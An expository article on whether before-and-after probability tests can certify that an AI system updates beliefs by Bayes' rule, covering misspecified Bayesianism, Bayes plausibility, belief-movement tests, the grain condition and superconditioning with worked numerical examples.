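# Can behavioural tests show that an AI system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule?

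## Bayesian updating and what it would mean to certify it

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing degrees of belief when evidence arrives. It is the standard account of rational learning in much of statistics, economics and philosophy. Researchers have more recently begun to ask whether AI systems follow it, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They usually ask the system how probable a claim is, give it a piece of evidence, ask again, and check whether its answer changed by the amount the rule prescribes.

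Whether a system updates by Bayes' rule matters in practice. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, consider scientific work, where a model that helps run experiments has to shift probability between hypotheses as results come in, and may discard a viable hypothesis if it overreacts to a noisy result. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, are more concerned with safety. They expect a system with coherent beliefs to be easier to predict and steer, but also harder to hide things from, such as the fact that someone is evaluating it. So an evaluator might well want to certify that a system updates by Bayes' rule, or that it doesn't. Whether a before-and-after check can support such a certificate depends a good deal on what the certificate states.

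### The rule

The *state* is the unknown fact that the beliefs are about, such as whether a claim is true or whether a patient is ill. A *signal* is a piece of evidence that arrives between two reports of belief. The *prior* is the agent's probability for a state before the signal, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Here "posterior" means the later belief however the agent reached it, although many writers reserve the word for the output of Bayes' rule, because whether the agent used that rule is the point in dispute. The *likelihood* is the probability of a signal given a state.

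For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule combines these as follows:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

The numerator is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence occurs. The denominator is the probability that the evidence occurs, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* works through the case of Joe, a random member of a population in which 3% of people use heroin. Joe tests positive on a drug test that flags 95% of users and 10% of non-users. Among 1,000 people from this population, about 30 are users, and the test flags 28.5 of them on average. It also flags 97 of the 970 non-users. Of the 125.5 people who test positive, 28.5 are users, so the probability that Joe uses heroin is 28.5 ÷ 125.5, or 0.227. The positive result raises the probability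 more than sevenfold from its prior of 0.03, but Joe is still probably not a user.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives this as the odds ratio rule. Joe's prior odds are 3 to 97 and the likelihood ratio of a positive test is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, so his posterior odds are 28.5 to 97, which is again a probability of 0.227.

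Evaluators like the odds form because it lets them work backwards from an agent's prior and posterior. If the agent used Bayes' rule, dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio it must have used. Most of the trouble with behavioural tests comes from the assumption that the agent used Bayes' rule.

### The right rule on a wrong model

Suppose Joe's employer misreads the leaflet and believes that the test wrongly flags 1% of non-users, when the true figure is 10%. She starts at 0.03, multiplies correctly and arrives at 0.746. Her only mistake is about how the test produces its results.

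Economists call an agent a misspecified Bayesian if she updates by Bayes' rule using a subjective and possibly wrong model of her signals (Molavi, *Misspecified Bayesianism*). In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) list several ways to get the model wrong, including misjudging how noisy a measurement is, treating two related signals as independent (correlation neglect), and approximating an irregular distribution with a bell curve for convenience.

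Suppose a colleague of the employer knows the true error rates but overreacts to test results, squaring the likelihood ratio before multiplying it by the prior odds. She moves from 0.03 to about 0.74 after a positive test and to about 0.0001 after a negative one, whereas Bayes' rule with the true rates gives 0.227 and 0.0017. Bohren and Hauser classify this as geometric overreaction, a non-Bayesian updating rule in which the agent raises the likelihood ratio to a power greater than one.

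But an evaluator who sees only the colleague's probabilities could describe her differently. A perfect Bayesian who believed that the test catches 99.7% of users and wrongly flags 1.1% of non-users would report the same probabilities as the colleague, to within rounding, after either a positive or a negative test. Two updating processes are *observationally equivalent* when data of the kind collected cannot distinguish them, and these two are equivalent for anyone who collects only priors and posteriors.

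The same is true of rules other than squaring. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves that almost any non-Bayesian updating rule is observationally equivalent to Bayesian updating on some wrong model of the signals. The average posterior is the mean of the posteriors, weighted by how often each signal really occurs. The equivalence holds if the prior is a mixture of the average posterior, with positive weight, and some other distribution, which is called the grain condition. If the agent's model is correct, its beliefs must meet a much tighter condition, Bayes plausibility, under which the average posterior equals the prior.

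### Three claims a certificate might make

The IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) defines certification as a third party's attestation that an object meets "specified requirements". It takes this definition from the international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". "This system updates by Bayes' rule" can express at least three different requirements, which differ greatly in strictness.

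1. The system's outputs fit Bayes' rule under *some* model of the evidence.
2. The outputs fit Bayes' rule under the *correct* likelihoods, or under likelihoods that the evaluator has stated.
3. The system's *internal process* carries out Bayesian inference.

Claim 1 only requires that a suitable model exist. In Molavi's formal version, some joint distribution over states and signals must agree with the agent's prior, rule out no signal that occurs, and produce the observed posteriors when the agent applies Bayes' rule to it. Nobody has to know what that distribution is, and it need not be sensible.

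To make claim 2, an evaluator has to supply the likelihoods herself, usually by building a small world in which she knows them. Filbry and colleagues did this with ProteinWorld, a set of procedurally generated puzzles about fictional protein classes. They control every probability in the puzzles, so they can work out the right posterior. They test separately whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, because consistent answers can all be wrong. The stated likelihoods may also differ from the correct ones. If a prompt describes a witness as right 80% of the time and a system with a prior of 0.5 answers 0.7, its answer is wrong given the stated likelihoods, but it may have learned from its training text that such claims of reliability tend to be exaggerated.

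Claim 1 can hold where claim 2 fails, even in cases less odd than squaring. Suppose the prior for a statement is 0.5 and a newspaper's reports on statements of this kind are right 80% of the time. The newspaper reports that the statement is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the posterior should be 0.8. A second newspaper then reprints the story word for word. The reprint adds no information, so the posterior should stay at 0.8, but a reader who treats the two papers as independent sources multiplies by 4 again, reaches odds of 16 to 1 and reports 0.94. The reader passes under claim 1 because Bayes' rule gives 0.94 for two independent reports, but fails under claim 2 because the correct likelihoods give 0.8.

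A very simple program can satisfy claim 2 on a set of cases without satisfying claim 3. It outputs 0.8 when the newspaper reports "true" and 0.2 when it reports "false". For claims with a prior of 0.5 and a newspaper that is right 80% of the time, both answers are exactly correct, so the program satisfies claim 2 on every such case, even though it contains no prior, likelihoods or multiplication. If the newspaper is right only 60% of the time, the correct answers become 0.6 and 0.4, but the program still outputs 0.8 and 0.2. An evaluator who tested only with the first newspaper would miss this error.

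According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the Principle of Conditionalization requires that when a person receives evidence, their credences (degrees of belief) change "as if you followed the procedure". The principle constrains the resulting credences, and more than one procedure can produce them.

It is not obvious how much Bayesian machinery a system must contain for claim 3 to be true. A slightly better program might keep a tally, adding one for each independent report of "true" and subtracting one for each "false", and then look up the answer, which is 0.8 for a tally of one, 0.94 for two and 0.985 for three. This program never multiplies anything either. But each independent report multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so the tally is the base-4 logarithm of the odds, and one could reasonably call the program an implementation of Bayes' rule. Anyone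 who makes claim 3 therefore needs to explain which programs count as implementing the rule and which don't.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, offer one such account for language models that recommend flights to a user whose tastes they have to infer. They set four requirements of increasing difficulty. The model has to choose as a Bayesian would, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs in choosing, and get from the beliefs to the choice in the way the theory specifies. Only the first requirement concerns behaviour alone, and a model might meet it without meeting the others, because different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation.

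Claim 3 does not imply claim 2, either. Joe's careless employer carried out Bayesian inference step by step, and the probability she reached was still off by 0.5. She could correctly be certified for her process but not for the accuracy of her answers.

### The certification argument

An evaluator who concludes from a passed test that an AI system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule needs three premises, even if she doesn't state them.

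- **Belief premise:** the probabilities that the system reports are its beliefs.
- **Exclusion premise:** the test excludes non-Bayesian updating, so a system that updated in some other way would have failed.
- **Mechanism premise:** matching behaviour reveals the mechanism, so a system whose answers move as Bayes' rule prescribes is carrying out Bayesian inference inside.

The evaluator starts with only numbers. She either asks the model to write down a probability or reads off the probabilities it assigns to the possible next *tokens*, the fragments of text it reads and writes. Both methods give her an *elicited belief*, a probability obtained by a stated method. The belief premise lets her call this a belief, without the word "elicited". The exclusion premise lets her infer from a pass on this test how the reported probabilities change in general. The mechanism premise lets her draw a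 conclusion about the process that produced them, and so reach claim 3. She does not need the mechanism premise if she only wants to establish claim 1 or claim 2. If she is also willing to talk about the model's answers rather than its beliefs, she does not need the belief premise either.

People do reason this way, usually more carefully than the bare argument suggests. Imran and colleagues ask whether language models "internally perform belief updates" that approximate Bayes' rule. This is a question about mechanism, but their test is behavioural. They take priors, likelihoods and posteriors from a model's token probabilities and measure how closely its observed updates match those that Bayes' rule predicts from the model's own likelihoods. They conclude that larger models update their beliefs more consistently with the rule, which is a claim about degree and falls well short of certifying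 that a model follows it. They also question the premise about belief, saying it is unclear whether token probabilities, their proxy for the model's credence, accurately reflect the beliefs that would guide action. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask the more basic question of whether "belief" is a useful description of these systems at all, and treat it as something to settle by experiment.

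### Five agents

Five imaginary agents serve as test cases for the argument. Agents A to D judge claims, half of which are true, and each starts by giving a claim a 0.5 probability of being true. Each then sees one of two signals, "true" or "false". The two signals are equally frequent, and each is right 80% of the time. Agent E starts at 0. The table gives probabilities that the claim is true.

| Agent | Prior | Posterior |
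|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 after "true", 0.2 after "false" |
| B | 0.5 | 0.95 after "true", 0.05 after "false" |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 after "true", 0.3 after "false" |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 after either signal |
| E | 0 | 0.1 |

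## Bayes plausibility, or why the average posterior should equal the prior

The simplest check on an agent's updating is whether its average posterior equals its prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call this condition *Bayes plausibility* in *Bayesian Persuasion*. An evaluator can run the check without knowing the likelihoods or the true answers to her questions, which is useful because she often knows neither outside a laboratory.

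### Where the condition comes from

The condition follows from the law of total probability. A hypothesis is true either together with one signal or together with another, so its probability is the sum over the possible signals:

P(H) = P(signal 1) × P(H given signal 1) + P(signal 2) × P(H given signal 2) + …

For an agent who uses Bayes' rule, the left-hand side is the prior and each P(H given signal) is a posterior, so the right-hand side is the average posterior. In Joe's case, the drug test comes back positive 12.55% of the time, giving a posterior of 0.227, and negative 87.45% of the time, giving a posterior of 0.0017. Multiplying each posterior by its probability gives 0.0285 and 0.0015, which add up to the prior of 0.03.

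Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal would lead a Bayesian to exactly that distribution. Bayes' rule therefore puts no other restriction on the distribution. They note that others had already seen this, and that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler (1995) had used very similar methods to study repeated games in which one player knows something the other doesn't.

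An example in "Bayesian Persuasion" shows how much freedom the condition leaves. A prosecutor and a judge agree that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows this, so her probability of guilt rises to 0.5 after a "guilty" report and falls to 0 after an "innocent" one. These reports occur 60% and 40% of the time, so the average posterior is 0.3, equal to the prior. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, she convicts 60% of defendants even though she updates correctly and knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

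### The agent has to be right about the frequencies

The derivation tacitly assumes that the agent is right about how often each signal occurs. The law of total probability weights each posterior by the probability the agent gives to the signal, whereas an evaluator weights it by the signal's actual frequency, and the two averages agree only if these weights match. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the agent is right because she sees which investigation the prosecutor chose. Molavi points out that their condition, like Aumann and Maschler's, tests for Bayesian updating only under this assumption. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv's looser condition requires only that the agent's model allow the same signals that actually occur.

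Joe's employer doesn't meet this requirement, because she thinks the drug test wrongly flags 1% of non-users when it really flags 10%. She expects 3.8% of people to test positive. Her posterior is 0.746 after a positive result and 0.0016 after a negative one, and weighted by the frequencies she expects, these average 0.03, which is her prior. But 12.55% of people actually test positive, and weighted by the actual frequencies, her posteriors average 0.095, more than three times her prior. She therefore fails the check even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly.

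An agent can also be right about how often each signal occurs but wrong about how reliable the signals are. Agents A and B both start at 0.5 and see a signal, "true" or "false", that is right 80% of the time. A correctly moves to 0.8 after "true" and 0.2 after "false". B moves to 0.95 or 0.05, as a Bayesian would if it thought the signal was right 95% of the time. B still passes, because the two signals occur equally often, as B would expect, and its posteriors average 0.5. But B multiplies the odds by 19 after "true", when it should multiply them by 4. A pass therefore can't establish claim 2, that the outputs fit Bayes' rule under the correct likelihoods.

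### No predictable drift

When an agent reports a series of beliefs, the condition applies at every step. Given everything that has happened so far, the next belief should on average equal the current one. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*. The belief may change a lot from one step to the next, as long as the agent's current information doesn't predict that it will rise or fall on average. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance today but expects to say 70% next week on average, she already has reason to say 70% today.

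The martingale property can be tested in many ways. The evaluator takes any quantity that was known when the agent reported its current belief, multiplies it by the next change in that belief, and averages the product over many cases. For a Bayesian with a correct model, the average should be zero. Using the previous change in belief as the quantity tests whether changes tend to reverse or continue in the same direction. The Martingale Score, which researchers have used on language models, is one of these tests.

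*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) builds its test from a quantity that depends only on how far the current belief is from 0.5. It introduces the test with the example of Abigail, whose probability of a Republican win in the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then back to 44%. Someone who doesn't know what news she saw can't say that any of these numbers is wrong. Still, her belief has moved a lot and she is no more certain than when she began, which shouldn't happen often to a Bayesian.

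Two measures make this exact for a yes/no state. *Movement* is the square of the change in belief. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the current belief. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at certainty. Write q for the next belief. Then a few lines of algebra give

movement − fall in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Once the agent has reported p, only q can vary. If q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds for any kind of signal. It also holds for totals over a series, so if a Bayesian ends up certain, her total movement should average p(1 − p), where p is her first belief. Abigail's three changes have a total movement of 0.209, while her uncertainty rises by 0.019. One series like hers proves very little, because movement and the fall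 in uncertainty need to match only on average. For an agent who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement of 2.07 on a single series, much more than Abigail's, is enough to reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level. They believe the real cutoff is closer to 1.31.

The test can detect mistakes that make beliefs drift back towards 0.5, when the right-hand side of the identity is positive on average, or away from 0.5, when it is negative on average.

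Agents A and B both satisfy the identity after one signal:

- A moves by 0.3, so its movement is 0.09. Its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09.
- B moves by 0.45, so its movement is 0.2025. Its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, which is also 0.2025.

Neither result is very informative, because both agents start at 0.5, where 2p − 1 is zero and the two sides are equal whatever the agent does next. Even agent D, which goes to 0.9 after either signal, has 0.16 on both sides. The plain comparison of averages does reject D, because its average posterior is 0.9 and its prior is 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can never detect an error in updating from 0.5, so any evidence against B has to come from a later step.

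### What a second signal reveals about B

Suppose each agent then sees a second signal about the same claim, which is also right 80% of the time and is independent of the first, given whether the claim is true. If the first signal is "true", the claim is true with probability 0.8, so the second signal is "true" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Agent | After "true" | After "true", "true" | After "true", "false" | Average next belief |
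|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.5 | 0.838 |

A's next belief averages 0.8, the same as its current belief. B's averages about 0.838, well below its current 0.95, because its likelihoods imply a second "true" about 90% of the time and one occurs only 68% of the time. Those wrong likelihoods happened to imply the right frequencies when B's belief was 0.5, but they don't at 0.95.

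The identity now fails too. On the second step, B's movement averages 0.066 while its uncertainty rises by 0.034, a gap of 0.10. Over both steps, B's movement is about 1.6 times its fall in uncertainty. The evaluator wouldn't need many claims to notice the drift. Over 100 claims with a first signal of "true", B's average next belief has a standard error of about 0.023, and the drift of 0.112 is nearly five times that.

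B does update by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds by 19 after every "true" and divides them by 19 after every "false", as the rule requires of an agent who believes the signals are 95% reliable. The longer series showed that this belief is false.

### Calibration

An evaluator who knows which claims are true can detect B's error after one signal, without needing a second. An agent is *calibrated* if, for every p, a fraction p of the claims to which it assigns probability p are true. After a single "true" signal, B assigns probability 0.95 to claims of which 80% are true, so it is not calibrated.

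Calibration, however, compares each belief only with the outcome, not with the beliefs before and after it. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets everything except the latest signal. If signals are right 80% of the time and she starts at 0.5, she says 0.8 after every "true" and 0.2 after every "false". Her calibration is perfect, since 80% of the claims she puts at 0.8 are true. But when she is at 0.8 after one signal, her next belief averages 0.608, when it should average 0.8. She fails the movement test badly because her belief keeps switching between 0.8 and 0.2 without her ever becoming surer.

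Evaluators can combine the two approaches by adding the outcome to the end of the series as a final belief of 0 or 1. For B, the step from 0.95 to the outcome has an average movement of 0.1825, while uncertainty falls by 0.0475. With the outcome included, the movement test rejects B after one signal as well.

An agent that ignored every signal and always answered 0.5 would pass all of these tests. Its average posterior would equal its prior, its belief movement and uncertainty reduction would both be zero, and it would be calibrated, since half of the claims are true. Augenblick and Rabin regard this tolerance as partly a virtue, because a Bayesian may not have seen a piece of evidence. That explanation is hard to accept when the evaluator put the evidence in the prompt.

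The movement test can also miss biased updating when samples are small. In simulations with signals that are right 75% of the time, Augenblick and Rabin included an agent who overweights each signal by raising its likelihood ratio to the power 1.2. The test rejected this agent in only 23% of samples of 30 series and 62% of samples of 100. It detected overreaction better than the other martingale tests they tried, but it rejected an agent who updated correctly from a wrong prior of 0.6 about as often as it would reject a true Bayesian.

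### How people do on the test

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that volunteers made between 2011 and 2014 about geopolitical events. The data contain 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 forecasters on 291 events. Most forecasters didn't record a final 0 or 1 once an event was settled, so Augenblick and Rabin added it.

The forecasters changed their minds too much. Uncertainty fell by an average of 0.0683 per change of belief, and average movement exceeded that by 0.0137, which is 20% more movement than Bayes' rule predicts. The excess was more than four standard errors from zero, and 64% of forecasters individually showed excess movement.

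Excess movement also looks like a stable trait. Forecasters' excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half, and at 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. Random error in the reported numbers would also inflate movement, but to explain the whole excess it would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 for beliefs near 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausibly large.

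Market prices came much closer to passing. Augenblick and Rabin treated the odds on Betfair, a British betting exchange, as the market's beliefs. Across 7.4 million observations from sports matches, they found a ratio of 1.046, which fell to 1.012 when they left out very small trades. But the market clearly overreacted early in the matches and clearly underreacted later, which the average does not show.

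Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from, varying how strongly the card's suit indicated the deck. People overreacted when the suit pointed to the right deck less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to strong signals. The same pattern appeared in betting markets and in options on the S&P 500 share index, with too much movement long before the outcome and too little shortly before it. An evaluator who pools weak and strong evidence could therefore get a ratio near 1 from an agent that handles both badly, so it would be better to report the two separately.

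### What a failure leaves open

Augenblick and Rabin model common biases by raising the prior odds and the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' rule to separate powers, both of which equal 1 for a Bayesian. A power above 1 on the likelihood ratio produces overreaction, as with the employer's colleague, who squared it. A power below 1 on the prior odds produces *base-rate neglect*, in which the agent gives too little weight to what she believed before.

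Agent B fits this model as well as it fits Bayes' rule. A second agent who knew that the signals are right 80% of the time, but raised the correct likelihood ratio of 4 to the power of about 2.12, would also multiply the odds by 19, so its beliefs would match B's after every series of signals. Both would fail the movement test by the same amount, and a longer series of beliefs wouldn't tell them apart.

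For the same reason, the forecasters' ratio of 1.20 has several possible explanations. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, someone would produce that ratio by raising the likelihood ratio to a power of about 1.2, by mildly neglecting base rates (raising the prior odds to a power a little below 0.95), or by applying Bayes' rule perfectly while believing the signals to be right 79% of the time. Real forecasters read news of very uneven quality, so the last explanation is at least as plausible as the others.

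The difficulty remains even when the method behind the numbers is public. The baseball statistics website Fangraphs estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 0.931 over 11,753 games, which means the estimates moved too little. One possible reason is that the model of the evidence is wrong because baseball has changed and the old frequencies no longer fit. Another is that the algorithm uses a piece of information at one point in the game and drops it at the next, which no Bayesian would do. Augenblick and Rabin's example of dropped information would produce too much movement, so the low ratio somewhat favours the first explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter. A failed test shows that the updating rule, the model of the evidence, or both are wrong, and the evaluator needs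 some other kind of observation to find out which.

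## The grain condition and what stays testable when the agent's model may be wrong

To test the updating rule alone, an evaluator has to allow that the agent's model of the signals may be wrong, and look for patterns of belief that a Bayesian could not produce under any model. Very few such patterns exist. When a question has a finite number of possible answers, the only such pattern is that the agent gives an answer zero probability and later raises it above zero.

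### The condition as a mixture and as a bound

Under the grain condition in Molavi's *Misspecified Bayesianism*, beliefs fit Bayes' rule on some model if, for some number e greater than 0,

prior = e × average posterior + (1 − e) × some other distribution

The other distribution can be anything, and e can be tiny. If e is 1, the other distribution drops out and the condition becomes Bayes plausibility.

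The condition is easier to check in another form. Probabilities are never negative, so the last term can only add to the prior, and the prior of any event is at least e times its average posterior. Writing c for 1/e gives a bound that has to hold for every event:

average posterior ≤ c × prior

The argument also runs the other way. If the bound holds for some c above 1, then the distribution

(c × prior − average posterior) ÷ (c − 1)

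has no negative probabilities and adds up to 1. Mixing it with the average posterior, with weight 1/c on the average posterior, gives back the prior.

Under the bound, the agent's signals cannot on average multiply the probability of any event by more than c, but c can be very large, such as a million. With finitely many states, some c is always large enough to satisfy the bound unless the agent initially assigns a state a probability of exactly zero and later raises it.

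With infinitely many states, the grain condition is sufficient in the 2025 paper, and a variant based on partitions is both necessary and sufficient. In the January 2024 version of *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi proves that the grain condition itself is necessary and sufficient, but he counts an agent as Bayesian only if no signal occurs more than some fixed number of times as often as she expects. With finitely many states, this extra requirement does not change which beliefs pass.

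### A signal that never comes

Molavi's 2024 proof constructs a wrong model under which the agent's updating is Bayesian. It starts from the posteriors that the agent reported after the signals she saw, and adds one more signal that never occurs. In this model, she believes that each real signal has only 1/c of its true probability, and she assigns the remaining probability, 1 − 1/c, to the added signal. Her posterior after that signal would be the "other distribution" in the grain condition.

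Her posteriors now average to her prior when weighted by the signal frequencies she believes in. Multiplying each signal's believed frequency by the corresponding posterior gives a joint distribution over states and signals, and applying Bayes' rule to that distribution returns the posteriors she reported. The bound is needed only to keep the probabilities in the other distribution from being negative.

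Agent D, which starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.9 after either signal, looks like a clear case of bad updating. Its average posterior is 0.9 for "the claim is true" and 0.1 for "the claim is false". Dividing by the priors gives 1.8 and 0.2, so the smallest c that works is 1.8. The proof therefore credits D with expecting the two real signals with a total probability of 5/9, and with expecting a third signal, which would have sent it to 0, with probability 4/9:

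5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5

D's full model of its evidence looks like this:

| | Signal "true" | Signal "false" | Third signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 9/36 | 9/36 | 0 | 18/36 |
| Claim is false | 1/36 | 1/36 | 16/36 | 18/36 |

The third signal might be a retraction. D thinks that eight in nine false claims are retracted and that true claims never are. When no retraction arrives, D infers that the claim is probably true. It ignores what the source said because it thinks the words "true" and "false" carry no information. Given this model, 0.9 is the right answer.

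The model is strange, but any rival model must share some of that strangeness. Every posterior D reports is 0.9, so to bring the average down to 0.5, a model must assign a combined probability of at least 4/9 to signals that never arrive.

An evaluator can't work back from the beliefs to a single model. In Molavi's example, a group of agents all start at 0.5, then a quarter of them go to 0.8 and the rest become certain. No model with only two signals can explain this, because everyone ends up above 0.5. In Molavi's solution, the agents expect a missing signal with probability 0.4375. Shrinking both real frequencies by the same factor, as the proof does, gives a different model in which that probability is about 0.474, and it fits the reported beliefs equally well.

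Molavi's set-up also makes it as easy as possible to reject Bayesian updating. The analyst observes beliefs without noise, has a very large group of agents with the same prior and the same way of responding to signals, and knows how often each signal really occurs. Taking any of this away would only make rejection harder. But she doesn't know what the agents expected to see, and this alone is enough to make D consistent with Bayesian updating.

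### Three conditions from strict to loose

How much an evaluator can rule out depends on how wrong she lets the agent be about the signals. Bayes plausibility requires the agent to be right about how often each signal occurs. The grain condition allows it to be wrong about those frequencies and to expect signals that never occur.

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, arrived at a condition between these two while studying laboratory experiments. They argue that such experiments test a theory of updating together with the subjects' conjectures about how the experiment works. If nothing limits those conjectures, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. Standard updating becomes testable again when the experiment's design limits what subjects can suppose.

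In Molavi's account of their condition, the agent may be wrong about how often each signal occurs but must expect exactly the signals that can occur. The prior must then lie in the relative interior of the convex hull of the posteriors, meaning that it is a weighted average of the posteriors in which every weight is positive. The weights represent the signal frequencies the agent expected.

Agent C starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.9 after "true" and 0.3 after "false". The two signals are equally frequent, so its average posterior is 0.6 and it fails Bayes plausibility. But if C thought that "true" would come only a third of the time, its posteriors would average 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, which matches its prior. C would then believe that the source says "true" for 60% of true claims and about one in 15 false claims. That is a believable model of a cautious source, although the real figures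 are 80% and 20%.

The table runs all five agents through the three conditions.

| Agent | Prior | Average posterior | Bayes plausibility | Shmaya and Yariv | Grain condition | Smallest c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 1.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1.8 |
| E | 0 | 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | None |

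The last column is more informative than the passes and fails. Under any model that makes the agent a Bayesian, at least one real signal occurs at least c times as often as the agent expected. A large c therefore means that only a badly wrong model could make the agent's updates Bayesian. A small c doesn't prove that the agent updates well, as B shows. An agent that read the signals backwards, moving to 0.2 after "true" and 0.8 after "false", would also have a c of 1 and pass all three conditions, because a Bayesian who believed the source usually lies would update the same way.

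For a yes/no question, Shmaya and Yariv's condition excludes only an agent whose belief sometimes rises but never falls, or sometimes falls but never rises. With more possible answers, it excludes more. Suppose an agent gives three suspects a probability of 1/3 each and then sees one of two clues. After one clue it reports 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and after the other 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The third suspect's probability falls to 0.2 either way, so no weighted average of the two posteriors gives that suspect 1/3, and the agent fails Shmaya and Yariv's condition. It still passes the grain condition, because it may have expected another clue that would have pointed to the third suspect.

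### Superconditioning

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell had already found the same bound in 1982. They asked when a change from one probability distribution to another could have come from conditionalization, in which the agent learns that a proposition is true and adopts her old probabilities given that proposition. They did not require the agent to be able to express the proposition. Their theorem, which Huttegger (2024) restates in *Superconditioning*, is that a suitable proposition exists in some richer space of possibilities if and only if there is a fixed number B such that no state's new probability is more than B times its old one.

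This is Molavi's bound with a single posterior in place of the average. For a move from 0.5 to 0.9, the smallest B is again 1.8, and the proposition the agent could have learned has a prior probability of 5/9. The remaining 4/9 is the probability that the proposition is false, whereas in Molavi's proof it is the probability of the missing signal.

Huttegger extends the theorem from one posterior to a set of possible posteriors, and the condition becomes much stricter. He assumes that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition, so exactly one of them is true and no signal can fall outside the list. The change in belief then fits conditionalization if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. This result is close to Shmaya and Yariv's condition, but Huttegger allows some weights to be zero.

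Without the partition, only the bound remains, and Huttegger points out that it excludes little. An agent could be certain of a proposition on Monday and of its negation on Tuesday, and both beliefs could still come from conditioning one prior on different evidence.

Huttegger himself asks whether results like these make Bayesian updating too easy to satisfy. He grants that the propositions in the richer space may be "mere mathematical artifacts" that correspond to nothing the agent could learn. In one of his examples, an agent has two possible posteriors, each giving probability 0.9 to her holding the other. Something has clearly gone wrong with an agent so mistaken about her own opinions, but her change of belief can still be represented as conditioning, provided her prior is a weighted average of the two posteriors. Huttegger concludes that the existence of such a representation is at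 best a necessary condition for rational learning.

He also applies the theorem to a machine imagined by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a probabilistic automaton whose engineer can see its probabilities shift but cannot say what it has learned. Skyrms suggested that the automaton might be conditioning on propositions in its machine language, which the engineer cannot access. Using Huttegger's theorem, she could work out from the shifts whether this is possible, but not whether it is happening.

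### When the evidence has a plain meaning

A tester might hope that a perverse response to evidence in words would be harder to explain away than one to an abstract signal. A sentence has content, so responding to it perversely seems to be a mistake whatever model the reader has.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, show that this hope is mostly misplaced. They study agents who receive statements about probabilities, such as "the chance of rain tomorrow is between 60% and 70%". An updating rule assigns a posterior to each statement. The rule is "minimally responsive" if, when the agent hears that an event has occurred, she lowers the probability of every state outside the event and of no state inside it. Dominiak and colleagues prove that every minimally responsive rule has a Bayesian representation, meaning that Bayes' rule would produce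 every posterior under some set of likelihoods for the statements. They first show that a representation exists exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors with every weight positive, and then that minimal responsiveness guarantees such weights.

The definition restricts very little. An agent who hears that a claim is true may raise its probability only very slightly. The definition also leaves open how she responds to any statement other than that an event has occurred. For example, it allows an agent to start at 0.5 and then, depending on which of three statements she hears, move to 0.6 if told that the claim is true, to 0.4 if told that it is false, and to 0.01 if told that it has at least a 90% chance of being true. A Bayesian would do the same if she expected the three statements with probabilities 0.695, 0.205 and 0.1, and thought that people give a claim "at least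 a 90% chance" almost only when it is false.

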